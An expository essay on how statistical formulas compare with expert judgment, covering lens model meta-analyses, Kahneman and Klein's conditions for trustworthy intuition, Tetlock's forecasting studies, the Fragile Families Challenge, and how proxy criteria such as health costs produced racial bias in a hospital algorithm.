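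Dawes describes a study in which researchers asked one partner in each of 42 couples to record how often the couple made love and how often they fought. Of the 30 couples who called themselves happily married, only two fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a later group of 27 people, the difference between the two rates correlated 0.40 with ratings of happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone. Subtracting one rate from the other required no fitted weights, but a person had to identify the two cues.

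Equal weights are most likely to beat fitted weights when data are scarce. According to Dawes, a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones do. In the Illinois study, which had 90 students and 10 cues, equal weights predicted better than regression. They were about a quarter less accurate than regression in Goldberg's study, which had 861 patients and 11 scores. Across 136 studies, Grove and Meehl likewise found that weighted linear formulas gave the best results and that unweighted sums of raw scores did not seem to work as well. An organization with thousands of recorded cases therefore has no reason to use equal weights.

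The scaling of the cues can decide whether a model beats the judge it is based on. In 1979, Dawes knew of only one published study in which models of judges had failed to outperform the judges. In that study, by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified about 74 percent of the firms correctly, and the models of them about 72 percent. Goldberg then noticed that many of the financial ratios used as cues were highly skewed. After he rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72 percent of the models beat their officers. Because Goldberg made that adjustment after seeing Libby's result, the study is not strong evidence for either side. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

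### Estimates from 259 tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), averaged the terms of the equation over 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version has 249 tasks.) Mean environmental predictability was 0.79, consistency was 0.80, and the match between the judges' weights and the right ones was 0.81. C averaged only 0.05. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the models of the judges would have reached 0.64.

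On these averages, inconsistency and poor weighting reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Replacing judges with models of themselves would close a bit more than a third of the gap between the judges and the best linear formula. That formula's 0.79 overstates how well it would predict new cases, though, because it measures how well equations fit the cases they came from. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, many with only two or three cues, and their cues predicted the outcome far better than Goldberg's test scores predicted a diagnosis.

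The type of task affected people's weighting more than their consistency. The match between their weights and the best weights averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. People were most accurate (0.66) when all the cues deserved equal weight, and least accurate (0.51) when each cue deserved more weight than all the lesser ones together. They were also less consistent in those unequal tasks.

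In the 27 tasks with expert judges, models of the judges gained only 0.01 in accuracy on average, compared with 0.11 in the tasks with novices. Experts had a C of 0.17, so they used valid information that the linear equations missed, which almost made up for their inconsistency. After adjusting for C and for how predictable the tasks were, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues. The experts' accuracy averaged 0.49, while the best linear equations for the same tasks reached 0.74. A model of an expert may therefore be hardly worth building, even where a formula fitted to outcomes would be much more accurate.

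Models gained most when the task was predictable and the judges were inconsistent and knew little beyond the coded cues. They gained less when the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves instead of reading them off a sheet. A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), also found that models outperformed judges, by a wider margin when the criterion was objective than when it was a subjective rating or a test score. Measurement error probably makes all these correlations too low. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* found that researchers underestimate both the accuracy of judges and the success of the models unless they correct for such errors.

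### What depends on the task and what on the person

If the judge has no extra knowledge, the best linear formula's lead over the judge is

Re·(1 − G·Rs)

Re is a property of the task and limits both the formula and the judge. If the cues don't predict the outcome, the formula has no advantage. The part in brackets describes the judge. With G at 0.8 and Rs at 0.7, the admissions officer in the example achieves 56 percent of the accuracy the cues allow.

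The division between task and judge isn't exact. Having many cues makes good weighting harder, and training with the right feedback can improve the weighting. In the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people were more consistent when the outcome was more predictable, but there was no such relation in the laboratory. C depends on both the task and the judge, since the case must contain something that the formula lacks, and the judge must notice it and use it correctly.

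How well the cues can predict the outcome (Re) depends partly on the people who choose and code them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features and then rated the overall severity. These ratings were practically uncorrelated with how long the patients lived. A regression on the coded features did predict survival, but it relied on the doctors' skill in reading the biopsies.

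An organization can reduce inconsistency without outcome data, by averaging several people's judgments or by replacing a person with a model of that person's judgments. It can also use equal weights without outcome data, if it correctly identifies which cues matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. But it needs a record of how past cases turned out to find better weights or to learn whether an expert's extra knowledge improves predictions.

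## Predictability of the environment: where experts gain skill and where formulas gain most

The cues limit how accurately a person or a formula can predict an outcome, but this limit doesn't determine which of the two will come closer to it. Experts need a fairly predictable environment to become skilled, yet formulas have mostly beaten them at tasks where the outcome was hard to predict. People often treat these two points as one, citing a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that distinguishes them.

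Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition serves them well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The fire commanders Klein studied rarely compared options. They usually thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein explain this as recognition. Something about the fire reminds the commander of earlier ones, and a plan comes to mind from memory. They trust such intuition only if the environment offers valid cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They call an environment highly valid if identifiable cues have stable relations to later events or to the results of possible actions.

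Experts can use cues they can't name. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and pieced together a list of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

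Experts can feel certain of their judgments even when they lack skill. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt certain.

Both conditions concern whether the expert has skill, and a formula may have more even when both are met. Chess masters meet them as fully as anyone, yet computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s. Kahneman and Klein say that experienced clinicians may predict better than novices and still do worse than a linear model. When an expert fails, a formula may fail too, because the cues may predict nothing.

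### The two zones where formulas win

Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do significantly better than people when validity is low and when it is very high. When validity is low, people have trouble detecting weak regularities and applying them consistently, while a statistical analysis can find a weak cue and a formula will use it every time. When validity is very high, people are nearly always right and fail only when their attention lapses. Their example of the high-validity case is automatic transport in airports.

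| Validity | Example | Can experts become skilled? | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| About zero | Picking stocks | No | Neither |
| Low | Predicting which loans will default | Only slightly | Formula |
| Fairly high | Commanding at a fire | Yes, with practice and feedback | Expert, or no clear winner |
| Very high | Running trains between airport terminals | Yes, but attention lapses | Formula |

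The winner in the firefighting row is an inference, since Kahneman and Klein cite no study that tested commanders against a formula.

Under the lens model, the claim that formulas gain most when validity is low holds only if people are much better at using strong cues than weak ones. Suppose people achieve half the accuracy that the cues allow when environmental validity is 0.4, and 95 percent of it when validity is 0.9. The best formula then leads by 0.20 in the first case and by less than 0.05 in the second. But if people achieved half the possible accuracy everywhere, the formula's lead would grow as validity rose. If validity is only 0.1, the lead can't exceed 0.1 unless people do worse than chance.

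Kahneman and Klein write that people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, unless the feedback is misleading. They add that no study in Meehl's tradition found clinicians missing a highly valid cue that a formula used. The evidence is more mixed. Karelaia and Hogarth found a link between predictability and consistency only in field studies, and most of Libby's loan officers did no better than a single financial ratio that they had in front of them. Kahneman and Klein themselves note that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet often neglected important variables and were swayed by a player's looks.

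In their loan example, they call predicting default a low-validity task because few borrowers default. But a rare outcome can still be easy to predict, as a rare disease is if there is a reliable test for it. Rarity does give a loan officer few defaults to learn from, which is a problem of opportunity more than of validity. They credit automated lending with fairer decisions, faster decisions and lower costs, but give no figure for accuracy.

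### Validity is not certainty

An environment can be highly valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker. A player with four hearts and one card to come will complete a flush about one time in five. If it costs $10 to stay in and the pot holds $100, a player who stays in loses the $10 about four times out of five but gains more than $11 per hand on average. These odds don't change, so players can learn to recognize good bets.

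Their "validity" therefore differs somewhat from the quantity that the lens model measures. Over single hands of poker, the correlation between the quality of a player's bets and the money won would be low, because so much depends on luck. Bank lending looks similar in principle, with fairly stable odds and an uncertain result for each borrower. A large part of the difference is practice, since a poker player sees how a hand ends within minutes and plays thousands of them, while a loan officer may wait years for a handful of defaults.

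Kahneman and Klein give no numerical cutoff between high and low validity, and they admit that an environment's validity isn't always easy to determine. Anyone placing a new task in the table has to measure how well the available cues predict the outcome.

### One professional, several levels of skill

The psychologist James Shanteau had already sorted occupations by whether experienced people in them perform well. Kahneman and Klein report the two lists.

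- **Good performance:** livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
- **Poor performance:** stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

Most people on the first list judge static things, while most on the second predict human behavior. Shanteau identified task features that could explain the split: predictable outcomes, experience, good feedback and static material. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) uses the same split to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Decision researchers had mainly studied fields such as clinical psychology and found little skill, while cognitive researchers had studied fields such as physics and found a lot.

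The second list also closely matches the experts in the comparison studies. Psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers and personnel selectors supplied most of the judgments that formulas beat, and hardly any studies compared formulas with livestock judges or soil judges. The formulas' record therefore comes largely from fields where experts are weak, which fits Kahneman and Klein's low-validity zone. It is weak evidence of how a formula would do against the people on the first list.

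Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical of experts. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

Tasks that experts can and can't master sometimes sound almost identical. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) compares valuing a company's stock with predicting how its price will change. Analysts can value a stock because earnings and a few other figures explain most of what it is worth. Few can predict price changes over the long run, because other investors have the same figures and the price already reflects them. An analyst who regularly values companies correctly has good reason to trust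 those valuations, but not to trust their own price predictions. Kahneman attributes much professional overconfidence to people carrying their confidence over from a task they have mastered to one they haven't.

If skill depends on the task in this way, experts should have the largest lead over novices on problems of intermediate difficulty, because novices make few mistakes on very simple problems and expertise doesn't help with hopeless ones. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts* reports an experiment built around this idea, in which both groups worked on a complex and moderately ill-structured problem. The experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of information, evaluated them more consistently and were more accurate.

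### Political experts

The largest test of expert forecasting took place in an environment near the low end of predictability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. As Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was.

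Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. One group of experts, who drew on many kinds of evidence and often said "maybe", sometimes did slightly better than that rule. Another group, who explained everything with one big idea, did worse than chance. Formal statistical models did better than all of them. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, identifies the models as autoregressive distributed lag models, which forecast a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities.

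In this study, experts did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this result to the environment and put the validity of long-term political forecasting at close to zero. They argue that large historical developments are too complex to foresee, and ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

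But statistical models beat the experts, which counts against that reading. If the cues had predicted nothing, the models could have won only by luck. At least some of Tetlock's questions therefore belong in the low-validity row, where a formula should win under Kahneman and Klein's own scheme. A tie between experts and newspaper readers is also weak evidence that a task is impossible. The two groups could equally tie because the experts never got the feedback they needed to learn, or because the useful information was in the newspaper.

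Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons better than generalists did, even over the longest periods, but had no such advantage in predicting which borders would change. The samples were small, the forecasters were rushed, and a specialist was anyone with a relevant postgraduate education who considered the topic central to their profession. The result still casts doubt on the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead. It doesn't show whether a formula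 would have beaten the specialists, because the study compared them only with generalists.

Validity varies among shorter-range political questions too. Graefe (2018) argues in *Predicting elections* that experts can be expected to forecast elections usefully, because elections have clear outcomes that forecasters can learn from.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Tetlock's study tested how well people predict in a low-validity environment. In 2017, sociologists at Princeton ran a competition to test how much formulas improve in such an environment when they have far more data and computing power. The competition, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), used a survey that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables on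 each family, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes, which the organizers withheld, for the other half.

The organizers scored predictions by how much they reduced squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone, so perfect predictions score 1 and the average scores 0. The best predictions from the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45, about as good as Goldberg's simple rule for diagnosing psychosis.

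The organizers' own entry was a regression with four variables that an expert picked. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the time of the birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This regression was only slightly worse than the best submissions and beat many of the others. It relied partly on people continuing as they were, much as Tetlock's rule of predicting more of the same did.

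No social workers or teachers made predictions in the Challenge, so it doesn't show whether formulas beat experts at this task. It does show that a sophisticated formula may predict only slightly better than a simple one. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers considering a complex model to check whether it is accurate enough for its purpose and whether it beats simple models or domain experts by enough to justify the cost.

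### Why the predictions were poor

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a formula's average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded cues are identical. No method can remove it without new cues, so it sets the upper limit on accuracy that environmental validity describes. If it makes up 80 percent of the total variation, no prediction from those cues can explain more than 20 percent. Learning error is the gap between what the formula predicts for people with the same cues and their true average outcome. Fitting the formula to more cases reduces this gap.

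To see where the error came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had grades far from the best model's prediction. One boy, called Charles in the article, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term the survey covered he was working in the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning, and the survey had no question about neighbors like that.

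A social worker who knew Lola's family at the time could have known about the neighbor, which is the kind of extra knowledge that the lens model's C measures, but nobody could have known about Charles's basement six years ahead. The interviews also took place after the grades were in, when it is easy to find an explanation. The main interviewer didn't know the child's grades, but the family did.

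Sara McLanahan, one of the Challenge's organizers, described the uncertainty similarly in Princeton SPIA (2020), a report on the results from the university's school of public affairs. She said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. The Challenge can't determine which explanation is right. The submissions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the teams had found most of the predictive information in the data. But they had all learned from the same 2,121 families, so they could also have shared the same learning error.

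Asking more questions may reduce irreducible error, but each new variable also gives the formula more to learn from the same number of families. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the six outcomes had been an unlucky choice by using the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median score was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a regression on a single, automatically selected variable, the additional modeling improved the score by a median of 0.01.

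Some outcomes were far more predictable than others, although the families and the data were the same:

| Outcome at age 15 | Score |
|---|---|
| Whether the main caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median for outcomes about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Median for outcomes about the child only | 0.02 |

Height was among the outcomes with high scores, yet a simple regression on the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted it as well as the winning model did. Validity therefore depends on the specific outcome and cues, and calling all "life outcomes" unpredictable is too broad, just as it is for politics.

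Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on about 2,100 families, and other data could give better results. They cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large government registries, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Writing may be another useful source of data. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, though the result may not carry over to other generations. In both cases the improvement came from better cues, which can raise the limit on accuracy for people as well as for formulas.

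### What it takes to build a formula

A formula can win at a low-validity task only if someone is able to build one. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements, which they describe as stringent:

1. confidence that the list of variables is adequate
2. a reliable and measurable criterion
3. a body of similar cases
4. benefits that justify the cost of building the formula
5. a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete

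The five conditions don't include high validity. A bank can meet all of them even if its cues leave most of the uncertainty about each borrower unresolved, because it has many loans, a record of who repaid, and enough money at stake to profit from a small improvement. The Fragile Families researchers had a measurable outcome for every prediction and thousands of similar cases, but they had much less reason to trust that their variables were adequate, even though they had 12,942 of them.

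Validity is higher at a fire, but the requirements for a formula are harder to meet. To build one that predicts when a building will collapse, someone would have to record what commanders see and hear at hundreds of comparable fires, and commanders can't put much of that information into words. This difficulty may explain the lack of formulas in such work better than any proof that commanders would beat them.

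Kahneman and Klein add that people must keep monitoring a formula's accuracy while it is in use and watch for relevant changes in the environment. They also warn that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions. For example, an airport that automates its trains because drivers' attention lapses still needs attentive people to monitor the system.

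## A fixed, measurable outcome to predict

Kahneman and Klein list a reliable, measurable criterion among the requirements for building a formula. The criterion is the recorded outcome that predictions have to match, and it nearly always stands in for something people care about more but can't record as easily. Sarbin's counselors predicted first-quarter grades, which stood in for academic success. Burgess predicted whether the official record would show a parole violation. A parole board presumably cares more about whether the man commits crimes, and some crimes never reach the record.

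A formula that predicts the criterion well can still serve the goal badly. The comparison studies couldn't detect this because they scored both methods against the criterion. Social scientists use "validity" to mean whether a test score captures what it is supposed to, which differs from environmental validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies the idea to predictive tools and turns it into questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data suitable.

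### Scoring by averages

Once people agree on a criterion and a way of scoring predictions, simple algebra determines the best possible prediction. Recht takes this argument from decision theory, where it goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Each outcome is either 1 (success) or 0 (failure), and a method's result is its average score over all cases. People with the same recorded data must get the same prediction, because the method uses only that data.

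Consider one group of people with identical data. Suppose a share q of them succeed, and the method predicts p for each. If S(p, 1) is the score when a person succeeds and S(p, 0) the score when a person fails, the group's average score is

q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

The overall result is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size. The outcomes affect a group's score only through the group's outcome rate, q, so under any scoring rule the best prediction for the group depends only on q.

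Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a single group, the average works out to

q·(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is irreducible error. The second is learning error, which is zero when p equals q. Suppose 70 percent of a group succeed. The table compares two experts with a formula that predicts 0.7 for every member.

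| Who predicts | Predictions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.7 for everyone | 0.21 |
| Expert who wavers | 0.9 for a random half, 0.5 for the rest | 0.25 |
| Expert with extra knowledge | 0.9 for a half of whom 90% succeed, 0.5 for a half of whom 50% succeed | 0.17 |

Both experts use the same two numbers equally often, but only the second assigns them to the right people. An expert could also be partly right. If the true success rates in the two halves were 80 and 60 percent, predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.21, the same as the formula. More than half of the difference this expert sees has to be real for the expert to do better than someone who ignores it.

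The ranking can change under a different scoring rule. If only the hit rate counts, the best strategy is to predict success for everyone, which is right 70 percent of the time. An expert who predicts success for a random 70 percent and failure for the rest is right only 58 percent of the time. The expert with extra knowledge is right for 90 percent of the better half but can't do better than 50 percent in the other half, which averages 70 percent. That only matches predicting success for everyone, although the same knowledge gave this expert a clear lead under the Brier score.

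Recht calls this "metrical determinism". The choice of metric fixes the best action, so statistical rules are more accurate than intuition almost by definition. The algebra proves that no one who has only the recorded data can predict more accurately than the group's outcome rate. But a formula has to estimate that rate from earlier cases, which introduces learning error.

The proof also doesn't apply to an expert who has more information than the formula uses, as the experts did in most of Grove's studies. Such an expert can treat people with identical records differently and can still win on average, as the expert in the last row of the table does. The choice of scoring therefore matters less than Recht's phrase suggests.

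### The actuary's final word

Clinicians often objected that they could tell when a patient was unlike the others in the table, or that they felt surer than usual about a particular case. Meehl replied in the last paragraph of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes, that "always the actuary will have the final word", because the only way to judge such a claim is to study how often clinicians are right when they make it. If their record is still worse than the table's, people should ignore the claim.

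The expert in the example could take this test by picking in advance the 50 people out of 100 who are most likely to succeed. If 45 of them succeed, the expert has information that the formula lacks. If only 35 succeed, the same 70% rate as in the whole group, the expert's greater confidence in them has no predictive value.

Grove and Meehl give a similar reply to clinicians who say the comparison studies don't apply to them personally. Suppose 20 studies tested five clinicians each, and only one or two of the 100 beat the formula. A clinician who claims to be that good needs a track record to show it. Grove and Meehl add that a clinic could collect one easily, because its staff already make predictions every day and a trainee or clerk could tally the hits and misses.

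Meehl's argument for comparing experts and formulas by counting is persuasive when both sides accept the criterion. The count can favor either one. But a therapist may say that a patient has improved in a way the symptom scale misses, and counting can't resolve a disagreement about what to count. Recht makes a related point about doctors and judges, who often consider benefits that actuarial evaluations leave out. Those benefits may well be real, but without a record of them nobody can check how well the doctor or judge produces them.

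### When health costs stood for health needs

American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems have used commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Such algorithms scored about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates from the late 2010s. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 percent for enrollment and asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th percentile.

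The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost in the coming year. By that measure it worked, since Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

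Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a formula that predicted costs correctly would underestimate how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care, and that discrimination and distrust also reduce how much care Black patients receive. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

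The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest in data held out from training.

| Criterion | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
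| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own criterion and reasonably well on the others. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could have defended any of them, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The case shows how much can go wrong with a criterion, but it gives little support to expert judgment. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If it had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, 18.3 percent would have been Black. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9 percent would have been. Obermeyer and colleagues say the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by the researchers' own test, the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent could easily be chance.

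The enrolled patients had 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions. The same number of patients chosen by predicted cost would have had 4.7 percent, and by predicted health, 7.6 percent. So even the formula that predicted cost, a poor criterion, would have chosen sicker patients than the hospital enrolled. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors worked from the algorithm's list and administrative rules limited who could join.

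The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost prediction with another formula, an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. But even a count of chronic conditions is only a proxy for the programs' goal, which is to help patients. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most.

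Developers continued to use cost as a yardstick after 2019. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported on an AI model said to sort patients into risk groups more accurately than an existing model, CMS-HCC. It compared the high-risk groups by average yearly cost, which was $31,078 for the new model and $22,219 for the old one. Those figures show that the new model finds expensive patients, as the algorithm Obermeyer's group studied also did.

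### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Some clinicians told Meehl that they wanted to change what patients would do, not predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely. They are right, but the comparison studies tested predictions of the outcome itself, not of how much a treatment changes its likelihood. Suppose one patient has a 90 percent chance of recovering with a treatment and 85 percent without it, while another has a 50 percent chance with it and 20 percent without it. A formula that predicts recovery among treated patients, as Wittman's scale for electroshock therapy did, ranks the first patient higher, although the treatment helps the second far more.

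This gap is central to the critique by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term "predictive optimization" for decisions about individuals based on machine-learned predictions of their future. Jon Kleinberg, Obermeyer and two other researchers had argued in a 2015 article that many policy decisions need only a good prediction, much as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, since the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions are like that, and they found none in their own analysis. For example, a college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving to move to another city. A decision can also change the predicted outcome. A court may set higher bail because a defendant's predicted risk is high, and the higher bail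 may itself make another offense more likely.

The objection is stronger for treatment than for selection. An employer choosing among applicants mainly wants to know how well each would perform if hired, and a prediction of performance comes close to telling them. But Wang and colleagues point out that the most productive salesperson may be rude to customers and make colleagues less productive, so hiring the applicants with the best individual predictions may not produce the best sales team. Performance itself is also measured by proxy. Companies have used one-year retention for flight attendants and average client ratings for tutors, and Yu and Kuncel's study of managers used supervisors' ratings.

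Recorded outcomes also reflect what people have already done about a risk. One hospital algorithm predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that relied on this prediction might stop giving these patients the care that kept their risk low.

People may also change their behavior once they know the criterion. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they could expect to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their kidneys. Wang and colleagues report that this was one reason the proposal was rejected.

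A review of 387 articles, reports and web pages found 47 potential examples of predictive optimization. The reviewers checked eight consequential ones against seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. For Velogica, a tool for predicting life insurance risk, the evidence for all seven objections was partial or circumstantial.

The 2023 draft called the whole practice "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden of justification on developers. In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues (2024) say instead that the problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". Neither wording contradicts the comparison studies, because Wang and colleagues didn't test whether experts predict better. Several of their objections apply to experts too, since a hiring manager can't directly observe an applicant's future performance either. They acknowledge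 that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and the alternatives they suggest include simple eligibility rules and lotteries among qualified applicants.

### Unequal costs of errors

A hit rate treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Burgess's table for Joliet shows how much can depend on this. If the parole board had held the 110 men who scored below seven points, it would have prevented 76 violations and kept 34 men in prison who would have completed parole. Releasing everyone would have been the better policy for anyone who thinks that imprisoning a man needlessly is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a parole violation (76 divided by 34). Someone who thinks violations are much worse might prefer the cutoff of ten points, which would have held more men. (The table covers only men who were in fact paroled, so it can't show how the others would have done.)

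Recht's derivation still applies when one kind of error is worse than another. The score S can include any penalty that people assign to each kind of error, and the best decision for a group still depends only on its outcome rate and those penalties. The data can't determine the penalties, however, and Wang and colleagues say that for most applications there is no consensus on how to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

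A formula that gives a probability leaves its users to decide how to weigh the possible errors. Two parole boards could agree on a 30 percent risk of violation but make different decisions, and each could explain why. A formula that outputs only "release" or "hold" has a weighting built into its cutoff, perhaps set by a programmer who never considered how bad each error would be. An expert who decides by intuition also weighs the errors, but other people can't see how, and the weights may change from one case to the next.

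### Several aims at once

A university may want students who earn good grades, finish their degrees and contribute to campus life. If it can measure each aim and agree on weights, it can combine the measures into one index and predict that, as the manufacturer did with health and cost. Lens model research found that when several measures rise and fall together, quite different weights produce similar rankings. But in Obermeyer's study, the predictions of cost and of health were highly correlated, and the choice between them had a large effect on which patients would get help.

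Some aims conflict no matter how they are weighted. Suppose the people in one group violate parole more often than those in another. Theorems that Wang and colleagues cite imply that if a formula's probabilities are accurate for both groups but don't predict perfectly, it can't also have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed cases in each. An institution has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and it can't settle that by collecting more data.

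Officials often write eligibility rules around a vague idea, such as helping the "deserving", and never test whether the rules achieve it. Requiring an institution to name a criterion has some merit because it makes the choice visible to people who might object. The disadvantage, according to Wang and colleagues, is that an algorithm applies one settled answer to everyone, whereas people deciding by hand can keep debating their values as they go.

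### Aims settled during the work

Sometimes the work itself helps people discover what would count as success, so the criterion can't be fixed at the start. A patient may see a therapist about insomnia and decide after two months that the real problem is an unhappy marriage. A forecast of sleep quality made at the first session could still be scored, but the score would no longer reflect what either of them wanted from the treatment. The same can happen when a client commissions a house, or when someone gives an AI agent a loosely worded goal.

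Kun (2026), reviewing Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, summarizes its test for when a mathematical solution is appropriate. The objective must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people with a stake in the result must agree that a mathematical answer is good enough in practice, and the problem must be expressible as optimization. Other problems call for moral values and less formal expertise. Above all, people should keep the power to change rules that no longer serve them.

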